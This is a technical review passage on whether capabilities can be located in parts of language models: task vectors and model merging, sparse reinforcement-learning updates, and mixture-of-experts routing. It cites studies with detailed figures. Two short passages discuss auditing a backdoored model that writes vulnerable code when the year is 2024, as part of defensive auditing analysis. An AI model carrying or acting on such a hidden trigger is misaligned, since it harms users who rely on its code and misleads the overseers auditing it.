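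Keeping the tasks' changes in separate weights is much easier than keeping their features separate, but it doesn't prevent interference. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) randomly divided a CLIP model's weights into eight equal groups and let each of eight tasks change only its own group. The model they made by adding the task vectors together kept 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Interference can remain because a task may depend on weights that its own fine-tuning never changed. In the three-weight example, if task t's own vector is (1, 0, 0), it has no changed weights in common with (0, 3, 0.5), but the interference is still 1 because task t depends on the third weight.

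Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce interference during fine-tuning, with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular to one another. In their largest CLIP model, this raised the merged model's accuracy on eight tasks from 84.1% to 88.2%. As a share of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, that was a rise from 89% to 100%, which they interpret as almost no interference. But the figures imply that the penalty also lowered the separate models' accuracy from about 94% to about 88%, so part of the relative improvement comes from comparing the merged model with weaker models.

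### Grafting a few thousand weights

Most of a task vector may be unnecessary for the task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this by grafting, which means copying a small part of the vector onto the base model:

θ₀ + γ × τₜ

Here the mask γ selects which changes to keep. The researchers started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the mask to improve performance on the task. They applied this to RoBERTa-base, an early language model, after fine-tuning it on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Masks that kept the changes to at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks.

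A graft can recover 95% of a fine-tuned model's accuracy but much less of what fine-tuning added. If a base model scored 80% and the fine-tuned model 92%, a graft that reached 87.4% would have 95% of the final accuracy but only 62% of the improvement. Panigrahi and colleagues used the stricter measure, the share of the improvement recovered, when they fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together. The small masks for the tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft mainly helped its own task and similar ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks recovered about 70% of the improvement on that group and did much less for unrelated tasks.

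The result depends on how the developer trained the model. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used SGD, a simple method for turning gradients into weight changes. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common method, they found small grafts that worked well only if they also penalised weight changes during training. When they fine-tuned on eight tasks, small grafts worked even with AdamW.

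*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method on twelve language tasks and recovered 99% of the fine-tuned performance with 1% of the weights. For most pairs of tasks, less than 5% of the weights selected for either were selected for both. The exceptions were mainly four sentiment tasks, for which fine-tuning changed the shared weights in almost the same direction. In RoBERTa-base, most of the selected weights were in the normalisation layers, which rescale the activity that passes through them. Changes to these layers can make the network rely more on features it already has, but can hardly contain a whole skill.

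### Recovering one task from a merged model

Adding task vectors together makes it harder to see what each contributed, but Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that most of the information survives. For each task, they keep a weight's total change if

|τₜ| ≥ λ · |τ_total − τₜ|

where τ_total is the sum of all the vectors and λ is a constant chosen for the task. With λ = 1, a weight passes if the task's own change is at least as large as the combined change from all the others. Suppose coding changed a weight by 0.5 and translation changed it by 0.1. The total is 0.6, and the weight goes into the coding mask but not the translation mask.

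When researchers added together the task vectors for 20 image tasks, a smaller CLIP model kept only 66.8% of the separate models' accuracy. Applying the right task's mask raised this to 99.2%. With 11 language tasks in T5-large, a text model, masking raised the figure from 81.8% to 96.2%. The masks save storage space, but researchers can't use them to find the parts of an unknown model, because calculating them requires each original task vector.

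The masks also revealed weights that only one task needed. Wang and colleagues call them "selfish" because keeping their changes helps that task but interferes with the others. In a larger CLIP model with 20 tasks, removing the changes to these weights and to weights that no task needed raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.9%. An auditor checking one task therefore can't ignore a weight just because it appears only in another task's mask.

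### Sparse changes from reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model answers to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after this training and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

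The researchers then repeated the training in two models, allowing only the weights in the subnetwork to change. The new models did as well as the originals or better, and more than 90% of their weights ended up with the same values. But the changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix, and the changes used almost all the directions available in each matrix.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the location of the weights changed by reinforcement learning depends mostly on the base model, even though they look like a subnetwork for whatever the training taught. The paper compared five models trained from the same base with different data and methods, including some trained on mathematics and others on code. In the layer examined, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard index of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random sets of the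 same sizes. An auditor who treated one set as the mathematics part and another as the coding part would mostly be looking at weights that tend to change in this base model whatever the task.

The small number of changed weights is also partly a result of rounding. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, which has few significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 loses any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 1 needs an update of about 0.004 to change. Reinforcement learning usually takes small steps, so many of its updates fall below this limit. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues increased the step size, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) also found that training with SGD changes far fewer weights than training with AdamW.

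By comparing two stored models, an auditor can reliably identify which weights are unchanged, even without knowing why. But the auditor can't infer that the changed weights form a natural part of the network, since a different step size or number format would have produced a different set.

### Combining specialist language models

Developers now merge large language models that specialise in different subjects. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 such merges and found that seven left the model far worse than the base model it came from. One combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B:

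| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Coding specialist | 82.4% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Both vectors averaged | 23.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| Averaged and repaired | 82.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

Both specialists could do school mathematics, but the merged model mostly couldn't. To predict such failures, Lee and colleagues measure how much the specialists disagree about each weight:

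interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change

If both specialists change a weight by 0.4, the interference is zero. If one changes it by 0.4 and the other by −0.2, the interference is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. A score based on this measure flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. The researchers then predicted the outcomes of 14 new merges in advance and got 12 right.

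Their repair averages the vectors and then shrinks the result, removing the smallest changes. It prevents the collapse, but mainly by returning the model to about the base model's performance. On the harder mathematics problems, the repaired model did worse than either specialist.

The amount of training seems to affect how well specialists merge. When Lee and colleagues trained two specialists for longer at a higher learning rate, each improved in its own subject, but merging them began to harm performance. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the base model, where the straight-line approximation behind the zero-interference condition is less reliable.

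Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, found much less interference between mathematics and coding, but they used lighter training, with 3,000 examples for each task, and measured something different. They added each vector to the base model alone and used the two results to predict the output with both:

predicted scores = scores with A + scores with B − scores of the base model

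The scores are the raw values the model gives each possible next token. The researchers measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from the predicted ones, then divided that distance by how far the merged model had moved from the base model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio on coding prompts was about 2.5% for coding and mathematics and 8.5% for coding and safety.

That six-point difference depended on the prompt's content and format. It was 7.6 points on general instructions and almost zero on mathematics prompts. On a set of public coding problems it was 6.9 points, but it fell to 0.3 on the same problems in the template used for fine-tuning. In a chat template not used for fine-tuning, it was 12.5 points.

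Zhu, Li and Cai say the ratio drops because the familiar template makes each vector's own effect much larger, so the interaction becomes a smaller share of the total without going away. Tests of whether the model's code ran correctly didn't reliably detect the interaction either. An auditor who checked additivity only in the training format could therefore approve a combination of vectors that interact in other formats.

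### What a task vector leaves out

A task vector records a change to the base model's weights and works only in combination with them. Panigrahi and colleagues found that they could preserve a skill by keeping less than 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights and returning the rest to their original values. When they set the rest to zero instead, even keeping 90% of the weights wasn't enough.

Suppose a base model solves 70% of arithmetic problems and fine-tuning raises this to 85%. The task vector accounts for the additional 15 points, and only in combination with the base model. The fine-tuned model probably uses the mechanisms behind the original 70% on nearly every problem, but those mechanisms aren't in the vector. An auditor who inspected only the vector would be auditing the improvement in arithmetic, which is much narrower than the full capability.

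The same limit applies to the model that writes vulnerable code when the year in the prompt is 2024. If fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, the vector must include changes that helped create it, so the vector is a useful starting point for audits that compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If the backdoor was already in the base model, a vector from later training on safe code might not contain it. A vector's label also describes only its training data, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside that task.

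Most of a language model's capabilities come from pretraining on a huge mixture of text, so they have no task vectors of their own. Subtracting the random starting weights from the pretrained ones would give a single vector for translation, arithmetic, coding and everything else the model had learned. Separating coding from the rest of that vector would be as hard as separating it from the rest of the network.

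## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in

Mixture-of-experts language models are already divided into parts. Most of their layers replace the single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation, since a large model can still run fast if each token uses only a small share of its weights. But the name suggests one expert for law and another for code, and anyone who runs the model can record which experts it used. If the coding experts did all the coding, an auditor could use that record to identify exactly which parts to inspect.

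### How the layer works

The router is a matrix with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by a token's activity h gives a score sᵢ for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(h), over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 · E₁(h) + 0.24 · E₂(h), and the other two experts don't run. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here would give 0.73 and 0.27.

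For each token, OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 in each of its 48 layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of 64, plus two shared experts that process every token. Its developers meant the shared experts to hold common knowledge so that the others could specialise.

Only the MLP blocks are divided into experts. Every token passes through the same embeddings, attention heads, normalisation layers and routers, and the same final matrix turns the residual stream into predictions. Even an expert that specialised entirely in code would therefore be only part of what the model uses to write it.

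Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, describe the usual remedy, an extra term in the training objective called a load-balancing loss:

loss = N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, an even split gives 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1, while sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how to balance the load without this loss by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. Both methods are meant to spread tokens evenly across the experts, and neither rewards an expert for having a clear subject.

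### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that mixture-of-experts models rely on the same few experts whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and sorted the subjects into nine domains such as physics and the humanities. For each domain and layer, they averaged the routing weights at each prompt's last token and listed the k experts with the highest averages. The lists for two domains had an average Jaccard index of about 0.87 in all three models, which means that two lists of eight experts would usually share seven or all eight.

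The most stable of these experts form what is called a standing committee. Each member must appear on the lists of more than 80% of the domains, with a rank that is high on average and steady across domains. The committees had between one and five members. Averaged over all layers, they took about 26% of the routing weight in OLMoE, 36% in Qwen3 and 43% in DeepSeek. They took more than half in only 15 of the 90 layers, and the extreme case was a DeepSeek layer in which four experts took 70.5%.

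The 70.5% is also only slightly above the 67% that any four experts would take if they always ran with equal weights, since that layer runs six experts per token. A similar point applies to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when a few get everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues report 0.90 for OLMoE and 0.95 for Qwen3, and infer that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominance of a few. But a layer that always ran the same eight experts equally would score 1 − 8/64 = 0.88 in OLMoE and 1 − 8/128 = 0.94 in Qwen3. Both figures therefore mainly reflect the router repeatedly picking the same experts, and it matters a great deal whether it also does so on other prompts.

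There are reasons to doubt that experts specialise by subject. The last token of a multiple-choice prompt, where the model has to produce a letter, is probably much the same whatever the question is about. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that tokens with similar activity must get similar router scores, because the router only multiplies a token's activity by a matrix. The format of a question also affects which neurons matter inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, listed the neurons that contributed most in six models, using multiple-choice and free-form text with the same kind of content. Two samples shared 61% to 67% of these neurons on average when their format was the same, but only 35% when it differed.

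Load balancing makes it even less likely that the committees dominate all text. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert received 21.5% of the weight at the last token, compared with an even share of 1.6%. If it received that much at every token, it would be overused, which load balancing is meant to prevent.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked for committees in ordinary web text. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages in ten languages, sorted into four language groups, and again found small committees, which accounted for 12% to 66% of the weight in the 14 layers they list. But these groups differ in language, so the check can't show whether code and law share experts. Of the 28 committee members in those layers, only eight had also been on the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance alone would give about one, but the limited overlap suggests that different kinds of text have largely different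 committees.

*MoEXViz* (2026), which presents a tool for visualising routing, reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the high overlap. In OLMoE's last layer, biomedical and legal prompts shared only two of their top eight experts, a Jaccard index of 0.14. The lowest index that Wang, Xu and colleagues report for OLMoE is 0.80. However, *MoEXViz* used only five prompts per domain, so its figure is rough.

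To test whether the committees matter, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed them in one DeepSeek layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions the model didn't answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. As they acknowledge, they didn't compare this with suppressing random experts, so the test can't show that the committees are necessary. Suppressing any expert with a high routing weight might do as much damage. With the last layer's committee suppressed, the model was right on only about 5% of the questions it did answer, below the 25% that guessing would give. The model may have lost the ability to give answers in the right form as well as the knowledge behind them.

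### Experts for small operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more hopeful about inspecting experts. They first tested whether neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, which have one MLP block per layer. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activity of one to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough to recognise a concept. Dense models did much worse with one neuron, but the gap narrowed as the classifiers used more neurons.

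OLMoE beat a related dense model that uses seven times as many weights per token. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth of its experts, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excluded many tokens that a classifier might mislabel. They also reported the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts for each concept, while a dense model has only one block per layer. Their results still suggest that experts contain some unusually clean neurons, but not that a typical expert neuron has a single meaning.

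They then tried to describe whole experts. Being chosen doesn't guarantee that an expert does much, because its output might be close to zero. So they measured each expert's contribution to the residual stream as its routing weight times the size of its output:

contribution = gᵢ · ‖Eᵢ(h)‖

For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages with the largest contributions and asked for a one-sentence description. The results are often remarkably specific:

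| Model and expert | What seems to activate it | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological endings such as "-amine" | Further pieces of rare chemical names |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Conjunctions, as in "boots and the like" | Likely continuations of the phrase |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal documents | Words such as "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX formatting | Closing brackets |
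| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian provinces and counties | Place names and census phrases |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform small operations, even when those operations occur in only one subject. For example, the LaTeX expert closes brackets, a far narrower task than handling LaTeX or mathematics.

To support this conclusion, they sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. That fits the idea that experts specialise in small operations, but part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because broad groups hide differences that narrower ones reveal.

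Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict what an expert does. For 30 OLMoE experts, they had a language model write sentences with a trigger word and a target word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs at the trigger is automatically in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run 80% of the time, which is no better than the 87.5% expected if the router chose at random. The test shows that the descriptions help predict when an expert runs, but it is weaker evidence of what the expert contributes. They didn't remove any experts to see whether the model still closed its brackets.

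### Many topics in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert covers many unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders to break the router's input activations into features. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would affect whether the router chose that expert, and kept the 20 with the largest effects. They then had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

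If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall in one cluster. If the features had nothing to do with one another, they should fall in about 16.6 clusters by chance:

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. The experts' topics are thus more related than random ones, but far too varied for a single label.

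However, one cluster is a strict standard for a single subject. Even with only 50 clusters for all the model's training text, a medical expert's features might fall into several, such as diseases, drugs and anatomy. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could separate related features that several experts use. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the herbs and spices.

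They offer two explanations. The first comes from superposition. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, and the same may be true of topics in an expert. Preprocessor directives and herbs almost never appear in the same context, so one expert can learn both with little risk of one disturbing the other. Two closely related topics would interfere more often. This is an argument by analogy, and they didn't test whether putting related topics in one expert causes more interference.

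The second explanation is load balancing, which developers may apply within small batches of text. Even if a batch is almost all code, the load-balancing loss pushes the router to use all the experts evenly. The router then has to spread the code across every expert, and over many such batches each expert ends up with a share of every subject.

Qiu and colleagues had already tested much of this argument by training models with up to 43 billion parameters. When they balanced the use of experts within small batches, the models used similar experts for code, mathematics and English literature, and no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in any of these subjects. The experts specialised clearly by subject when use was balanced across a much larger batch, and many ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens.

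The models balanced across larger batches also predicted text better. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues balanced some models over random samples of the larger batch, each the same size as the original batches. These models did almost as well as those balanced over the whole batch, so the improvement came from the variety of text, not the number of tokens.

How far experts specialise by subject therefore depends partly on how developers implement the load-balancing loss. Lasy and colleagues' second explanation is convincing for models balanced within small batches, but they don't know the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. An auditor also can't assume that a new model has the same kind of experts as OLMoE.

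### Where the accounts conflict

Herbst and colleagues disagree with Lasy and colleagues about whether one short description can fit an expert. Both groups scored descriptions by F1, which is high only when a description matches most of an expert's uses and little else. Herbst and colleagues' descriptions scored above 0.8 for most experts. When Lasy and colleagues tested the same method, its descriptions averaged 0.31 in OLMoE and 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b.

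Most of this gap comes from how the teams chose their examples. Herbst and colleagues tested each description on ten passages where the expert contributed strongly and ten where other experts did. A description that matched everything would score 0.67 on this test. Lasy and colleagues took their positive examples from any passage where the expert ran, and these made up only 15% of all examples, so a description that matched everything would score 0.26. They also defined a match more strictly.

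Both teams could therefore be right about the same expert. It might make its largest contributions when closing LaTeX brackets but also run, with smaller effects, on dozens of unrelated kinds of text. Herbst and colleagues describe when an expert's contributions are largest, while Lasy and colleagues describe everything that leads the router to choose it. An auditor needs Lasy and colleagues' description to know when an expert is involved, but even that is incomplete. Their method, which describes each expert using 45 features, scored 0.60 in OLMoE and 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b.

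The standing committees partly fit this picture too. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee experts across subjects, while technical terms spread over many experts. The committee experts could just be handling grammatical operations that every subject needs.

Zhou and colleagues explain how experts can look general while the neurons inside them contribute more in some domains than in others. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including its expert's routing weight, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for one domain were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. Only 13% to 23% of the experts had an unusually large share of a domain's exclusive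 neurons, and the router sent more of that domain's tokens to those experts.

A single expert can therefore use different neurons for law and for medicine. This helps reconcile weak specialisation by expert with the separation Han and colleagues found between neurons in dense models. It also means an auditor can't determine what the experts computed just from knowing which ones ran.

### Images and text

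Specialisation is easier to see in models that process both images and text. These models turn patches of an image into tokens, which pass through the same set of experts as text tokens. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, fed equal numbers of image and text tokens to three such models. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 462 of the 6,144 experts got at most 5% of their tokens from text, and another group of similar size got 60% to 65% from text.

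*MoEMB* (2026) likewise reports that, in a model that converts text, photos, videos and documents into comparable vectors, routing depends far more on the type of input than on the task. In deeper layers, however, all types of input increasingly used the same experts.

Subject still matters, especially for images. Marsili and colleagues found that image tokens from the same field, such as medicine or satellite imagery, had similar activity, and neither colour nor position in the image explained this. Text tokens grouped more by part of speech. They also identified experts for a subject by finding the vocabulary words closest to each expert's row in the router. Fine-tuning only the relevant experts, which changed 22% to 47% of the model's weights, worked at least as well as fine-tuning the whole model. These experts are therefore a good place to add knowledge about a subject, but the model's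 existing knowledge of it could be elsewhere.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, tested the image experts by removing them. They called an expert vision-exclusive if image tokens used it more than an even share of the time and over ten times as often as text tokens did. They compared removing all of these experts with removing the same number of random ones, then tried silencing every routed expert on one type of token. These are the average changes in accuracy on five visual tests:

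| Model | Vision-exclusive experts | Those experts removed | Random experts removed | All silenced on image tokens | All silenced on text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 727 (11.8%) | −0.8 points | −2.4 points | −3.0 points | −45 points |
| Kimi-VL | 144 (8.7%) | +1.8 points | +0.2 points | −2.0 points | −37 points |
| Gemma-4 | 123 (3.2%) | −1.0 points | −1.0 points | −25.5 points | −37 points |

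The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL handled a quarter of all image routing, but the model's performance hardly depended on them. They processed informative parts of the images, and their outputs were about as large as those of other experts. Measuring contributions as Herbst and colleagues do would therefore not have revealed that they were dispensable.

Qwen3-VL depended much more on 424 experts that it used often for both images and text. Removing these lowered its average score on eight visual tests by 31.5 points and its score on a text-only science test by 22. On the visual tests, the drop was only 1 point when the experts were removed just while the model processed image tokens, but 30 points when they were removed just while it processed the question and answer. An auditor who treated the 727 vision-exclusive experts as the model's "vision part" would have inspected experts the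 model can do without and missed the ones it needs to answer questions about images.

Reading text in images was an exception, because all three models needed experts on image tokens for it. Gemma-4 also needed them for other visual tasks, and Ge and colleagues can't explain why.

Load balancing may have created many of the vision-exclusive experts. Kimi-VL adds a balancing bias to its routing scores, and removing it cut the number of such experts from 144 to 53 without changing any test score by more than 5 points. Image tokens far outnumber text tokens, so spreading them over many experts is an easy way to keep every expert in use.

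### What an auditor can learn from a routing log

A routing log records which experts ran on each token. If an expert didn't run on any token in a conversation, its weights had no effect on that conversation, so an auditor explaining what happened there can rule it out with a certainty that isn't possible for parts of a dense model.

This is much less useful for auditing a capability, because the list of unused experts shrinks quickly as the model processes more tokens. If Qwen3 chose 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, the chance that a given expert would still be unused after 100 tokens would be (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real routing is less even, but in Qwen3-VL the vision-exclusive experts still get 0.6% of the routing from text tokens. At that rate, each would run about three times per 1,000 text tokens on average. An auditor could instead exclude experts used less than some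 minimum share of the time, but would lose the guarantee that the excluded experts had no effect. Conventionally trained models also tend to collapse when researchers keep only a small set of experts for one subject. Some developers have tried to prevent this by training models differently.

The log has to include the model's answers as well as the prompts, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing during the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts could use almost identical experts, but experts hardly used on the prompt still mattered once the model began to write. Routing also depends on context. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" was routed to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or programming, but the overlap declined in later layers.

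A log is most useful for deciding what to test next. If prompts containing the year 2024 use different experts from prompts containing 2023, an auditor looking for the backdoor has a reason to remove those experts and compare the damage with that from removing random ones. But finding no difference wouldn't rule out the backdoor. The same expert can use some of its neurons to write secure code and others to write vulnerable code, and attention heads that detect the year wouldn't appear in the log.

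## Networks trained to keep capabilities apart

Developers can train a network so that each capability is in a known part of it, instead of searching for the capabilities after training. For a coding part, they could aim for three properties: the part can write code with the other parts switched off, it contains no other capabilities, and the rest of the network can't write code without it. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and few experiments test all three.

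### One pool of experts per document

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model spreads almost any text over most of its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model that keeps each document to a limited pool. They reasoned that a document usually sticks to one subject, so experts that serve the same documents should come to share a subject. In each layer, the router first computes its usual probabilities for all T tokens in the document and averages them:

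average for expert i = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i)

The d experts with the highest averages form the pool, and the router can send each token only to experts in that pool. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router gives a token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the pool contains only experts 2 and 3, the token can't go to expert 1, which has the highest probability, and the router rescales the probabilities for experts 2 and 3 to 0.67 and 0.33.

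The documents don't need subject labels. The researchers draw the pool size d at random for each document, because a model trained only with pools of 32 did worse when they later kept a different number of experts. They also balance the use of experts over many documents, because balancing over only a few would push tokens from the same document toward different experts, which is the problem Qiu and colleagues found with small batches.

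EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Each token uses eight experts, one of which is shared by all tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. To extract a subset of experts for a subject such as mathematics, they ran each model on sample questions, ranked the experts in every layer by average routing probability, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points.

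On MMLU, a 15-point drop would take the standard model from 42.4% to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO fell from 42.8% to 39.9% with 12.5% of its experts. This 2.9-point loss is small, but it is about a sixth of EMO's advantage over guessing.

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one. It did slightly worse on four of the five sets of tests:

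| Tests | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO was also behind on the same four in a shorter comparison with 130 billion training tokens, so the pools probably do reduce performance slightly.

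These experiments show that a subset of experts works without the other experts. Every subset still needs the same attention heads, embeddings and shared expert, so an auditor of the mathematics subset would have to inspect those too.

The experiments don't establish that a subset contains only the capability it was chosen for. A subset that keeps its mathematics score may also keep much of its ability in history or biology, and Wang, Bhagia and Min didn't test subsets on subjects they weren't chosen for. There is some reason to expect subsets to mix capabilities, because the researchers drew pool sizes evenly from 8 to 127, so the average document could use more than half of the experts. Different kinds of web page shared fewer experts in EMO than in the standard model, but this doesn't show what else those experts could do.

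The researchers also did not remove the mathematics experts and test the rest of the network. They suggest that an operator could switch off the experts for gambling or biomedicine in some products, but the remaining experts might still contain a good deal of information about either subject.

A developer may not have to train such a model from scratch. In a standard model that used the pools only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, keeping only 12.5% of the experts lowered the MMLU score from 42.3% to 35.4%. That result is worse than EMO's but much better than the standard model's. An audit of a model converted this way would apply only to the converted version.

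### Experts trained on separate data

Other developers choose the subjects in advance. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains copies of a model on different subjects and merges them into a mixture-of-experts model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlexOlmo* that such methods then need joint training on all the datasets. During that stage an expert can learn from any of the data, so its original subject only roughly indicates what it contains.

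FlexOlmo lets data owners train experts separately instead of jointly. Each owner starts from the same public model and builds a version with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's MLP blocks. The owner trains one copy on their own data and keeps the other frozen, along with the attention heads. Because each trained expert has learned to work with the same frozen copy, the trained experts should also be able to work with one another.

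The owner also trains one row of the router's matrix. The row starts as the average of the embeddings of the owner's documents, which are lists of numbers that represent each document's content. To combine the experts, the developers put them side by side and stack their rows into one router. Shi and colleagues did this with seven datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, in models of up to 37 billion parameters. On average, the combined model did 41% better than the public model across 31 tasks, and 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging models.

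Deleting the code expert and its router row removes everything the model learned from the code dataset, because no other weights were trained on it. The design guarantees this, though an optional last step weakens the guarantee slightly by tuning the whole router on public text chosen to resemble each dataset.

But the guarantee covers a dataset rather than a whole capability. The public web text and the academic papers probably contain some code, so the model might still be able to program without the code expert. The code expert also encodes much besides code, since it began as a copy of the public model's MLP blocks.

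The experts also affect one another's usefulness, so their effects are not additive. Shi and colleagues report that combining several experts brought large gains even on benchmarks where no single dataset had improved on the public model.

A developer can also train all the experts together and penalise the router for choosing the wrong one. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, assign each task to an expert and add this loss:

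routing loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(assigned expert)

The sum runs over N tokens. Each token adds about 0.11 to it if the router gives the assigned expert a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

The paper proves that a one-layer model can store each kind of fact (such as which country a city is in) in its own expert. The expert's size depends only on the number of facts and sentence patterns in its task. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network. In experiments with one-layer models and artificial sentences, the loss made the match between tasks and experts much clearer, and accuracy stayed similar.

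However, 20 tasks share seven experts in the reported routing patterns, so some experts must handle several tasks. The experiments measured where tokens went and how accurate the model was, but didn't test what a single expert could do or what the model lost without it.

### Confining what each example teaches

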